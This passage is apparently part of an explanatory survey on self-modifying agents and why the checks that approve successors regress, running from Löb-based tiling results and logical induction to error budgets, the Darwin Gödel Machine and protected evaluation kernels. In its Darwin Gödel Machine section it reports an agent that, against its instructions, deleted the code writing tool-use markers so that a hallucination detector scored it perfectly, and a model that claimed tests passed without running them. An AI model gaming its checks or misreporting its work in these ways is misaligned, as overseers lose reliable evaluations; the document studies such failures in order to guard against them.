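These axioms are true whatever number κ is. If κ is 0, they have no effect, so everything *T* proves is true for κ = 0. If κ is 1, they mean that everything *T* proves is true for κ = 0, which the previous case showed. The same reasoning applies to κ = 2, κ = 3 and every later number.

In a simple version, an agent takes an action only if *T* proves that the action will prevent any failure for κ steps. Suppose the scheduler considers a successor that uses the same theory and rule, and the switch takes a week. It can argue as follows:

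1. No shift will be empty during the week of the switch. The scheduler proves this directly.
2. After that, the successor will act only if *T* proves that its action keeps every shift filled for κ weeks.
3. So if κ > 0, the successor's action will keep every shift filled for κ − 1 weeks.
4. Together with the first week, this makes κ weeks. If κ = 0, there was nothing to prove.

The scheduler can therefore switch. Its successor can use the same argument to approve its own successor. The number of weeks counts down inside each proof, but each new program again has to prove safety for κ weeks, not κ − 1. Someone who knows that *T*'s theorems hold for every κ can conclude that no shift will ever be empty. The scheduler can't draw this conclusion in *T*, because it would have to know that *T* is sound.

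Löb's theorem doesn't block the argument because the axiom always gives a slightly weaker statement than the one *T* proved. If *T* proves "if κ > 0, then φ", the axiom gives only "if κ > 1, then φ". The designer can't remove the difference by adding κ > 0 as an axiom, because *T* would then prove, for every statement about ordinary numbers, that the statement is true if *T* proves it, and *T* would be inconsistent.

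The agents' goal must also make sense for a limited number of steps. If the goal is "do nothing irreversible for κ steps", every agent can leave the button to the next, since waiting does no irreversible harm. The button then never gets pressed, although, unlike in the paradox, no agent has proved anything false. A deadline solves this, because the agent acting at the last step before it can't prove that waiting is acceptable.

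### Model polymorphism

Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar developed a related method for HOL4, the theorem prover that Davis and Myreen used to verify Milawa. HOL's logic can't prove its own consistency, so in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015) they take one assumption on trust, that an extremely large set (a "large cardinal") exists. This lets them construct a model of HOL inside HOL, meaning a mathematical structure in which all the theorems of the original logic are true. If that logic proves φ, then φ holds in the model. Their software then proves that φ means the same inside the model as outside, so φ holds outside it too.

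A single large cardinal supports only one level of trust, like one level of the tower. *Model polymorphism* assumes an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals and treats the level as a variable, so that a proof doesn't depend on a particular starting level. An agent can then apply its successor's theorem to a smaller model inside its own. The variable has much the same role as κ.

This brought reflection into a theorem prover that people use, although the paper includes no program that replaces itself. The method assumes that certain very large sets exist, which is much stronger than the usual axioms of set theory and can't be proved from them. If an agent's designers doubt that these sets exist, the method gives them less reason to trust the agent's successors than they have to trust Milawa's new checkers, which Milawa proves faithful without any assumption of this kind.

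### Assertible instead of true

Weaver's own proposal adds a symbol, *W*, for a property weaker than truth. *W*(φ) means that φ is *assertible*, which is to say that a perfect rational justification for φ exists. One of his axioms, called *capture*, is φ → *W*(φ). Others let *W* distribute over "and", "or" and "for every number". He leaves out *release*, which is *W*(φ) → φ, because anyone who accepted it would be affirming every justification at once, including those that use release. He also doesn't assume the law of excluded middle, "φ or not φ", for statements that mention *W*.

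With these restrictions, the theory can prove, as a single statement, that all its theorems are assertible. The argument goes through a proof line by line. An extra axiom makes the theory's main axioms assertible, capture makes that extra axiom assertible too, and each inference from assertible lines gives another assertible line. The theory thus proves its own soundness in the weakened sense of *W*. Weaver also shows that if the original axioms are true, the new theory never proves a false sentence of arithmetic or proves that such a sentence is assertible.

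He then changes the rule for acting so that *W*(φ) permits any action that φ permits. Suppose the scheduler's assistant reports that it has proved next week's timetable faultless, using the same theory as the scheduler. Without *W*, the scheduler has to read the whole proof before using the timetable, although it already knows that the proof will be valid. *W* lets it infer from the report that the claim is assertible, which is enough for it to use the timetable.

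Letting the scheduler act when it proves "the theory proves φ" would handle this case, but not every case. The scheduler might prove "φ is true or the theory proves φ" without being able to prove either part. Each part implies *W*(φ), so Weaver's rule still lets it act.

If the assistant is to act independently, the scheduler has to approve all its decisions in advance. Weaver's solution gives agent *i* an unknown number κᵢ, with κᵢ = κᵢ₊₁ + 1. The agent acts if it proves that the action leads to the goal with *W* applied κᵢ times. All the agents use the same theory, and each uses up one *W* by trusting the next. Any finite number of these equations can be solved in natural numbers, but the infinite list can't, because natural numbers can't decrease forever. Weaver suggests treating κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number, and doubts that the problem has a more standard solution unless someone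 changes its terms.

His argument requires a proof that the next agent will act, but activating another agent counts as acting, so apparently every agent in the line could be permitted to leave pressing the button to the next one.

### Giving up introspection

Weaver gives up release but keeps capture. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, by Seth Ahrenbach, instead keeps the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. Its two logics omit *positive introspection*, or Axiom 4, which says that an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it. They also omit the corresponding axiom for belief. Axiom 4 is the counterpart of the derivability condition C3, so without it the usual derivation of Löb's theorem fails. *Negative introspection* says that an agent that doesn't know something knows that it doesn't know it. The logics omit this too, because together with the truth axiom it implies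 Axiom 4.

The two logics place different conditions on belief. In one, an agent believes φ only if its beliefs leave open the possibility that it knows φ. The other requires only that the agent's *knowledge* leave this possibility open. An agent can therefore believe a claim on good evidence without believing that all its beliefs amount to knowledge.

Removing Axiom 4 isn't enough to make the logic of knowledge consistent, however. In 1963, the logician Richard Montague published a proof of inconsistency that uses only the truth axiom, the rule that an agent knows every theorem, and a self-referential sentence. Let *D* be equivalent to "the agent does not know *D*". If the agent knew *D*, then *D* would be true, so the agent wouldn't know it. The agent therefore doesn't know *D*. Since this is equivalent to *D*, *D* is a theorem. But the agent knows every theorem, so it knows *D*, which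 is a contradiction.

Both logics contain that axiom and that rule, and Ahrenbach insists that human-like agents can form self-referential sentences. But to show that Löb's theorem doesn't follow, he uses models that cover only ordinary formulas, not self-referential sentences. The logic of belief avoids Montague's argument because it has no truth axiom, but without that axiom an agent can't infer that something is true from the fact that its successor believes it. Ahrenbach proves no theorem about when an agent may approve a successor.

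### Limiting the length of proofs

A real program can read only proofs up to some length, so it may need to trust only those proofs. Let □ₙφ mean that *T* proves φ in at most *n* symbols. For any fixed *n*, a consistent *T* can prove □ₙφ → φ by checking every string of up to *n* symbols. If one of them is a proof of φ, then φ follows. If none is, □ₙφ is false, so the implication holds. But with 50 possible symbols and a limit of 1,000, there are more than 10<sup>1698</sup> strings to check, so a program that can read only 1,000 symbols could never use this proof.

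Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) shows that no general shortcut exists. Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about a number *k*, and let *f*(*k*) be a limit on proof length that increases with *k*. The limit must grow fast enough, roughly faster than the logarithm of *k*. Leaving out some technical conditions, the theorem is:

If *T* proves that □<sub>*f*(*k*)</sub>*p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*) for all large enough *k*, then *T* proves *p*(*k*) for all large enough *k*.

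Suppose *p*(*k*) is the claim that an empty timetable is faultless for a clinic with *k* nurses. This is false for every *k*. If *T* proved that every such claim with a short enough proof was true, it would also prove that empty timetables are faultless for all large clinics. A scheduler therefore can't justify trusting its successor in general just by limiting the length of the successor's proofs.

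It can still approve a successor with a much lower limit than its own, because it can then check every string the successor might accept. But the number of strings grows exponentially with their length, so each successor's limit would have to be roughly the logarithm of the previous one. The sequence of successors would end even sooner than most towers of theories.

Critch used the theorem to get programs to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Each program cooperates if it finds a proof, within its limit *k*, that its opponent will cooperate. Let *p*(*k*) be the statement that two copies with limit *k* both cooperate. Their code guarantees that a short enough proof of *p*(*k*) would make *p*(*k*) true. By the theorem, *T* then proves *p*(*k*) for all large enough *k*, and the programs can find such a proof within their limits. They therefore cooperate without nested simulations, since neither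 simulates the other.

### Probabilities in place of certainty

Alfred Tarski proved that no consistent theory of this kind can define truth for all its own sentences. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found that a system can come very close if it uses probabilities. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, they proved that there is a consistent way to assign a probability *P*(φ) to every sentence, including sentences about *P*, such that for all rational numbers *a* and *b*:

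If *a* < *P*(φ) < *b*, then *P*("*a* < *P*(φ) < *b*") = 1.

The system is therefore certain about its own probabilities to any finite precision, but not necessarily about their exact values. This small uncertainty prevents a contradiction. Let *L* be the sentence "*P*(*L*) is less than 1/2". The system can give *L* a probability of exactly 1/2. It is then certain that *P*(*L*) lies between 0.4999 and 0.5001, but gives a probability of 1/2 to *P*(*L*) being slightly below 1/2.

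The proof shows that such a *P* exists but doesn't give a program that could compute it. Fallenstein and Soares also report the procrastination paradox in this probabilistic system, so replacing certainty with probability doesn't automatically prevent an agent from trusting its successors too much.

Later work by Jessica Taylor, Christiano and Fallenstein used *reflective oracles*, imaginary devices that let an agent form hypotheses about agents as powerful as itself. Abram Demski explains in *Seeking Collaborators*, an appeal for help with tiling research, that such a device would let a computation look ahead to the output of any computation, including its own. He doubts that this is feasible in our universe. He adds that trusting someone is easy if you can predict everything they will do, so results that rely on these devices don't show how to trust a successor whose actions you can't predict.

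### What logical induction establishes

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues' *Logical Induction* (2016) presents a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them, and revises them each day. The probabilities act as prices in a market. If a bet that pays one dollar if a certain program eventually stops costs 70 cents, the statement that the program eventually stops has probability 0.7. The program sets its prices so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A program whose prices meet this condition is a *logical inductor*.

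If a logical inductor could predict that its later prices would be systematically too high or too low, a trader could exploit the pattern. The paper's *self-trust theorem* follows from this. Let *P*ₙ be the probabilities on day *n*, let *f*(*n*) be a later day, and let φₙ be the statement under consideration. Leaving out some technical details, the theorem is:

*P*ₙ(φₙ and *P*<sub>*f*(*n*)</sub>(φₙ) > *p*) ≳ *p* · *P*ₙ(*P*<sub>*f*(*n*)</sub>(φₙ) > *p*).

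The sign ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as *n* grows". The exact theorem replaces the sharp threshold *p* with a narrow range, because a self-referential statement could otherwise cause problems at exactly *p*.

For example, suppose the inductor gives a probability of 0.3 today that its probability for φ will be above 0.9 in 100 days. It should then give a probability of at least about 0.27 today that this will happen and φ is true. If it learned that it would later be more than 90 per cent confident in φ, it should be about that confident now. It doesn't need a proof of φ or a detailed prediction of its later reasoning.

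The theorem concerns the later beliefs of the same inductor, running the same algorithm. It doesn't establish whether a successor with a new algorithm would reason better or worse. It also holds only in the long run. It sets no date by which the error must be small, so it can't guarantee that the inductor's trust is justified on the day it considers a particular change.

Self-trust is also limited to beliefs and doesn't extend to decisions. A successor could predict the effects of its actions very well and still have the wrong goal. Switching changes what happens later, so the agent would have to compare its prospects with and without the switch, and the theorem doesn't provide that comparison. To justify changing itself, the agent would also need a decision rule and evidence about the particular successor.

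### Recent work on tiling and trust

Demski wants to extend this approach from beliefs to decisions. *Seeking Collaborators* describes a project planned for early 2025 to find decision theories that agents would choose to keep, and to prove that they would. It mentions a limited result of this kind for a decision theory based on logical induction. The project combines logical induction with *updateless* decision theories, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best in advance, even after it learns which situation it is in.

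In the discussion below the appeal, Demski says he has lost interest in approaches based on Löb's theorem. He thinks probabilistic results can be strong enough and have "much less suspicious-looking solutions". He would rather prove safety properties of a whole system than require a proof that every action is safe.

He still thinks similar reasoning may matter for cooperation, but hopes to replace Löb's theorem with Payor's lemma. By this lemma, if *T* proves □(□φ → φ) → φ, then *T* proves φ. Its proof uses neither a self-referential sentence nor C3, so it may be easier to apply to probabilistic reasoning.

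One commenter suggested avoiding the problem by keeping the top level of a learning system fixed while everything below it improved. Demski replied that if nobody understands the algorithm the system has learned, nobody can rule out that parts of it reason about self-improvement in their own way. Fixing the top level therefore doesn't settle how the levels below it will work, just as a sealed checker doesn't show how the planners it approves will work.

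The assumptions about self-modification have also become weaker. Demski describes two papers in *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026). *Understanding Trust*, which he wrote with Hsia and Rapoport, treats self-modifications as a separate class of actions that always work and whose effects the agent knows. *Communication & Trust* removes this distinction, and its agent considers that any action might disrupt its own computation. Demski calls this an incremental improvement. It suits real computers better, since a program can damage itself through an ordinary action, such as deleting the wrong file.

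A further project would study trust between different reasoners. *Abram Demski*, a page from MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, describes a plan to represent human scientific and philosophical progress with one logical inductor and AI progress with another, and to ask when the first should trust the second. Garrabrant and colleagues' self-trust theorem doesn't answer this question, because it covers a single inductor at different times. Demski considers work on tiling still very theoretical and expects it to take a long time to produce concrete advice that isn't already obvious.

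## Does the regress end when every check is bounded?

A real checker stops each trial after a fixed time and considers a limited number of drafts. The theorems that rule out a perfect checker assume neither limit. Moser and colleagues prove that with both limits, a simple search always finishes and never makes a mistake, as long as "better" means a better score within the time limit. The limits also stop simulations from nesting endlessly, but they don't stop a program from getting worse through a series of changes that each pass the check.

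### A search that always finishes

The *bounded score* of a program *p*, written *J*<sub>T</sub>(*p*), is 1 if *p* outputs 1 on input 0 within *T* steps, and 0 otherwise. Anyone can compute it by running *p* for *T* steps. The search also limits the number of proposals to *B* and gives the generator at most *T*<sub>E</sub> steps to produce each one. It works as follows:

1. Run the current program for up to *T* steps and record its bounded score.
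2. Run the generator for up to *T*<sub>E</sub> steps to get the next proposal. If none arrives in time, skip it.
3. Run the proposal for up to *T* steps. If its bounded score is higher than the current program's, return it and stop.
4. After *B* proposals without success, answer "none found".

With *T* = 1,000, *T*<sub>E</sub> = 500 and *B* = 10, the search simulates at most 1,000 + 10 × 1,500 = 16,000 steps. Any proposal it returns has a higher bounded score. If all *B* proposals arrive in time and at least one has a higher bounded score, the search returns one. This is Moser and colleagues' Theorem 3. The limits can differ from program to program, as long as the search can compute them before it starts.

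The self-defeating successor *q*, which ruled out a perfect checker, is not a problem for a bounded check. *q* runs the whole check on itself and then does the opposite of what the verdict predicts. Suppose *q* could finish within the limit, in *m* steps. The check inside *q* would have to simulate all *m* steps and then compare the scores, which would take more than *m* steps in total. But the check is only part of what *q* does, so it can't take longer than *q* itself. Therefore *q* doesn't finish in time, its bounded score is 0, and the search correctly rejects it.

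By the unlimited standard, the search has still missed an improvement. A successor that guessed the verdict by a quicker method would gain nothing, because the search's result depends on the successor's actual output. If the successor outputs 1 in time, it earns the higher score.

Time limits end nested simulation for the same reason. Any simulation a shadow runs uses up the shadow's own time, so a time limit on the outermost trial also limits every simulation inside it. But if the scheduler gives each draft an hour's trial, a successor that also gives drafts an hour can't complete a full-length check during its own trial. The trial therefore tests how well the successor plans but not how well it judges other planners, and the 20-week checker did its damage by judging badly.

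### Three improvements that halve the true score

*Drift* is a fall in true performance across a series of changes that each passed its check. In Moser and colleagues' example, drift occurs even though the checker makes no mistakes. They score programs on several tasks. The true score counts the tasks a program eventually solves, and the bounded score counts those it solves within the limit.

Suppose the clinic's checker tries six weeks and allows ten minutes for each timetable. The first planner solves all six weeks but takes more than ten minutes over each. Every later draft makes the planner fast on one week and unable to solve another:

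| Planner | Solved in time | Solved late | Never solved | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After change 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After change 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After change 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The bounded score rises with each of the three changes, so the checker accepts them all, but the true score falls from six to three. None of the planners refers to the checker or tries to deceive it.

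Whether the clinic has lost anything depends on why the limit is ten minutes. If a timetable that took longer would be useless, the bounded score is the right one, and the last planner is the best of the four. If the limit only saves computing time and the clinic could wait overnight, the clinic has lost half of its timetables. Limiting the range of trials can have the same effect, since a planner can get better at the weeks on file while getting worse at others.

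Moser and colleagues suggest keeping a short limit for routine checks and occasionally re-evaluating the program with a longer one. A single trial with an overnight limit after the first change would show that the true score had dropped from six to five. The clinic could then return to the original planner, if it had kept a copy. But the longer trial is also bounded, so a program that works even more slowly could fail it too. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast drift can grow when whatever proposes the changes adapts to the schedule of re-evaluations.

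Exhaustive trials can also take too much computation. Moser and colleagues extend their theorem to programs that interact with a changing environment. They assume a fixed number of rounds, finitely many actions and observations, a time limit on each action, and computable probabilities and rewards that are exact fractions. The search must then go through every possible course of events. If the clinic sends one of ten staff lists each week, there are 10<sup>20</sup> possible courses over 20 weeks. A checker can try only a sample of them, so it may reach the wrong conclusion.

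### A budget for errors

Statistical methods can limit how often samples lead to wrong conclusions. In the early 1990s, Jonathan Gratch and Gerald DeJong built COMPOSER, a program that improved a planner by adding rules to guide its search. COMPOSER adopted a rule only after results on sampled problems gave enough evidence that it raised the planner's average performance. Users chose the acceptable risk of error in advance.

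To keep small risks from adding up, a self-modifying program can set a total error budget δ and allot part of it to each test. One allotment gives test *i* an error probability of at most

α<sub>i</sub> = 6δ/(π²*i*²).

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so the allotments never add up to more than δ, however many tests follow. The chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances, even if the errors depend on each other. With δ = 0.05, the program therefore has at least a 95 per cent chance of never accepting a change that fails the standard.

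The number of trials each test needs follows from Hoeffding's inequality. If *n* independent scores lie between 0 and 1, the chance that their average exceeds the true average by at least ε is at most e<sup>−2nε²</sup>. Suppose the clinic wants planners that succeed in more than 90 per cent of weeks, and accepts one only if it succeeds in at least 95 per cent of its trials. The margin ε is then 0.05. To keep the risk of accepting an unsuitable planner below α<sub>i</sub>, the clinic needs

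*n* ≥ ln(1/α<sub>i</sub>)/(2ε²).

The clinic might instead compare each draft with the current planner, whose true success rate it doesn't know. The difference between two scores can be anything from −1 to 1, and this wider range requires four times as many trials, each with both planners:

| Test | Allowed risk of error | Trials against a known threshold | Trials against the current program |
|---|---|---|---|
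| 1 | 1 in 33 | about 700 | about 2,800 |
| 10 | 1 in 3,300 | about 1,620 | about 6,480 |
| 100 | 1 in 330,000 | about 2,540 | about 10,160 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 33 million | about 3,460 | about 13,850 |

The thousandth test needs only about five times as many trials as the first. If the allotment halved with each test, the thousandth would need about 139,000 trials against a known threshold.

### What the budget assumes

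Wu and colleagues, who described the statistical Gödel machine in 2025, set out the conditions for such a guarantee. The trials must use fresh random cases, drawn after the draft is final, so that nobody can tailor the draft to them. The clinic could draw repeatedly at random from its 200 weeks, but the guarantee would then cover only those weeks. The clinic must also fix the number of trials beforehand or use a test designed for repeated looks at the results. Otherwise it could keep adding trials until a lucky run pushed the average above the threshold. Failed tests use up their allotments too, and restarting the program must not reset the count.

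Above all, the checker must stay the same. If test 50 installs a checker that exceeds its allotment at test 51, the sum of the allotments no longer limits the total error. Wu and colleagues therefore put the scoring, the access to test data, the statistical test and the record of the budget in a protected layer that no draft can change. Any change to this layer needs a separate argument. An error budget thus also relies on a fixed checker, but uses statistical evidence instead of proof.

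Wu and colleagues' experiments show that an error budget can be useful but isn't always worth the extra evaluations. In one experiment, a program learned how finely to divide a curve when estimating the area beneath it. When it adopted every change that did better on eight sampled problems, 76.5 per cent of 2,000 runs included at least one change that was not an improvement. With an error budget, no run did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8 to 77.7 per cent, but the program used about nine times as many evaluations. A simpler method, which allowed a 5 per cent risk in every test, also made no errors and used fewer evaluations than the error budget.

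In a set of artificial problems, the budget reduced the share of runs with an error from 3–4 per cent to about 0.2 per cent or less. Nearly all the errors it prevented were ineffective changes rather than harmful ones. It also blocked some real improvements, so the programs ended with lower scores than under the simpler method.

The method has also worked on a small scale with a real learning system. An image classifier tried several settings for its further training, and the best appeared to gain almost 12 percentage points. A test with 25,000 fresh draws confirmed the gain, and the system adopted the change. The next candidate had looked 0.4 points better during development but showed no gain in its test, so the system did not adopt it.

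A lifetime budget can eventually stop self-improvement. As the allotments shrink, each test requires stronger evidence. Wu and colleagues prove that if the strength of evidence from any one test has a fixed limit, the program will almost certainly accept only finitely many changes. Their theorem gives no useful estimate of when self-improvement will stop.

### Judging changes afterwards

A program can also adopt a change first and judge it by its results. Schmidhuber and his colleagues developed such a method in the 1990s, the *success-story algorithm*. The program keeps a list of the changes still in force, together with the code each one replaced. At certain times it calculates the reward per unit of time since each change. These rates must rise from each change to the next, and the rate since the earliest change must exceed the rate over the program's whole life. If either condition fails,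 the program undoes the most recent change and checks again, until the remaining changes satisfy both.

Suppose the scheduler earns a point for each faultless week. It had 20 points when it made change A in week 40, 48 when it made change B in week 80, and 60 in week 100. The rates are:

- 60/100 = 0.60 over its whole life,
- 40/60 = 0.67 since change A,
- 12/20 = 0.60 since change B.

The scheduler keeps change A because the rate since A is higher than the rate over the scheduler's whole run. The rate since change B is lower than the rate since A, so the scheduler restores the code that B replaced.

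The method needs no simulations, so it can't lead to simulations nested inside one another. It also counts the results of later changes for or against the change that led to them. If the scheduler adopted the 20-week checker and then the planner that leaves gaps, the weeks with gaps would count against both. If there were enough of those weeks, the method would remove the planner first and then the checker. A check before adoption would have had to predict that the checker would lead to these gaps.

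But the evidence arrives only after the harm. Undoing the changes would restore the scheduler's code but wouldn't make up for the shifts that nobody worked. The method can also keep a useless change because of good luck. If the clinic has a quiet summer after such a change, the rate rises and the change may stay until the autumn. Finally, the record of rewards, the stored code and the rule for undoing changes must remain intact. A change that disabled this rule would remain however badly the program did afterwards.

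### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known working system relies on tests, not proofs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that improves a coding agent, which is a language model plus Python code that lets it read, write and run software. The agent rewrites that code, including its tools and way of working, while the language model stays the same.

The process starts with one agent, which can run commands and edit files. Parents come from an archive, with preference given to those with few children. A language model studies records of a parent's attempts at test problems and suggests a new feature, which the parent adds to a copy of its own code to produce a child. The child tries ten tasks, then 50 more if it does well enough. On one of the two benchmarks, the strongest children try 200 tasks in all. A child enters the archive only if it can still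 edit code. *Hyperagents*, which Zhang and colleagues later based on this design, also takes parents from an archive and uses the same first two rounds of tasks.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks it tried from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. When the original agent made all the changes to its descendants, progress soon tapered off. The system also did worse without an archive, when it always built on its latest version.

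Some of the gains carried over to tests the system had not used. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score. This is good evidence that the run as a whole produced a better coding agent, but the evidence for individual changes is much weaker. With 60 trials per test, a known threshold and a total error probability of 5 per cent, a change would have to score about 17 percentage points above the threshold at the first test to be certified as an improvement using Hoeffding's bound. At the eightieth test it would need about 32 points, compared with a gain of 30 over the whole run.

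Because the archive keeps earlier agents, a wrong verdict does less harm and the system can accept a temporary drop in performance. The line of agents that led to the best SWE-bench result includes two that scored lower than their parents. A checker that required improvement at every step would have rejected both.

The Darwin Gödel Machine involves no nested simulation, because a child doesn't have to produce and test children of its own during its trial. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent better at coding will also be better at rewriting itself. Each agent does write its successor, but the checker stays fixed throughout because the benchmarks, the archive and the rule for choosing parents are outside the agents' control.

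### A perfect score without the markers

Fixing the checker didn't prevent one agent from gaming it. When the language model was given a long record of earlier work, it sometimes wrote out an imaginary use of a tool as if it had happened. In one example, it reported that software tests had passed although it had never run them. Zhang and colleagues ran a separate experiment to see whether the Darwin Gödel Machine could correct this fault.

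The agent's code added special markers to the record whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool's output. An agent could score up to 2 points for avoiding such imitations and using tools whenever it should.

One agent scored 1.67 by genuine means, such as removing imaginary tool results from the text. Another got a perfect 2.0 after two changes. Against its instructions to leave the markers alone, it had deleted the code that wrote them, so the detector found none in the model's text, whether or not the model was still inventing results.

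The agents could neither see nor change the detector. Zhang and colleagues report that gaming was more frequent when the agents could see it. But the markers came from code that the agents could edit, so one agent was able to defeat the detector without changing it. Eurisko's H59 had exploited the same kind of weakness. Zhang and colleagues found out what the agent had done by reading its changes, which the system keeps for every agent in the archive.

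### Does a good score mean a good parent?

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) questions the assumption that better coding agents make better changes to themselves. It reanalyses the Darwin Gödel Machine's runs and finds no sign that changes by better agents raised scores more. Self-editing instead helped by producing working agents more often. On SWE-bench, 49 per cent of attempts produced a working agent when agents edited themselves, compared with 33 per cent when the original agent did all the editing. On Polyglot, the figures were 75 and 23 per cent. As its descendants changed, the original agent's rate of producing working agents on SWE-bench fell from 42 per cent in the first half of the run to 23 per cent in the second.

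*Beneath the Surface* (2026) tests whether the agents that score highest also produce the most improved successors. It compares four groups of four agents, has each agent produce three modified versions under the same procedure, and measures their average improvement. The highest-scoring agent did not produce the largest average improvement in any of the groups. Four groups are a small sample, but they show that an agent's own score can be a poor predictor of how much its successors improve.

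The Huxley-Gödel Machine tries to measure this ability more directly. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's *clade* is, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. Like the success-story algorithm, it evaluates a change partly by what comes after it, but its evidence comes from trials rather than from work in the world.

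### Rewriting the improvement procedure

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed routine turns the test records into instructions for the next change. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues remove this restriction. Like Schmidhuber, they want to avoid an "infinite regress of meta-levels", so they combine the part that carries out tasks and the part that proposes changes into one program, which can edit both.

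The resulting agents improved in several fields. Their accuracy in predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper rose from zero to 71 per cent, although the original agent scored zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. Their score for designing rewards to train a simulated four-legged robot rose from 0.060 to 0.372. When the original improvement procedure was held fixed, accuracy on the paper task was still zero and the robot score rose only to 0.213.

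The improved procedures also worked on a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. With 50 attempts each to produce a better grader, the original procedure had a median result of zero, while procedures developed on paper review and robotics achieved large gains. Zhang and colleagues note that these results don't establish unlimited or accelerating self-improvement.

Making the proposer editable ends the regress of improvers but doesn't affect the checkers. In the main experiments, the language models, the evaluation and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues also report early trials in which the system could change the rule for choosing parents. That rule is part of the checking because it decides which programs have successors, so these trials come closer to the regress of checkers than the main experiments do.

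*Predict Before You Modify* (2026) builds on this design by adding a component that forecasts the effects of a proposed change, so that the agent can revise the change before the evaluation. The forecaster can evolve too, with updates proposed every five generations. The program can therefore rewrite this check, which is somewhat like Yudkowsky's shadow, but it can't rewrite the evaluation that follows. A bad forecaster may waste attempts, but the fixed evaluation still tests the result. The language models and the rule for choosing parents also stay fixed.

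*L3M* (2026) explains why even a system with formal proofs needs an outside standard. L3M is software for running and improving groups of agents. It is written in the proof language Lean, and agents can also work on its source code. An agent that can edit everything could weaken the statement of a theorem or add a convenient assumption, and the proof checker would then pass a worse system. L3M's remedy is to let someone other than the improving agent control the specification and the evaluation criteria, and to check which assumptions each proof uses.

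*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent with a similar division. Its editable files include the instructions and procedure of the part that proposes changes. A protected *kernel* grades each proposal, and no proposal may alter the kernel's files. Each proposal includes a prediction of which tasks it will fix, and the system uses a proposer less if its predictions keep failing. A person must review any proposal that produces a gain of more than 0.3 before it takes effect. This rule might have caught the agent that deleted the markers, since gaming often produces a suspiciously large gain.

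The kernel accepts a change if the scores on two sets of tasks fall by no more than 0.03 and the cost is at most one and a half times the current version's. A small tolerance is reasonable because scores vary by chance, but it lets small losses accumulate. If each change is compared only with the latest version, ten changes could lower the true score by 0.3 and multiply the cost by almost 58 without any of them breaking the rule. Wu and colleagues point to earlier research on this kind of gradual decline in medical prediction software, where it is called "bio-creep". An occasional comparison with the original version would reveal the decline, provided someone had kept the original and the tests still measured what users wanted.
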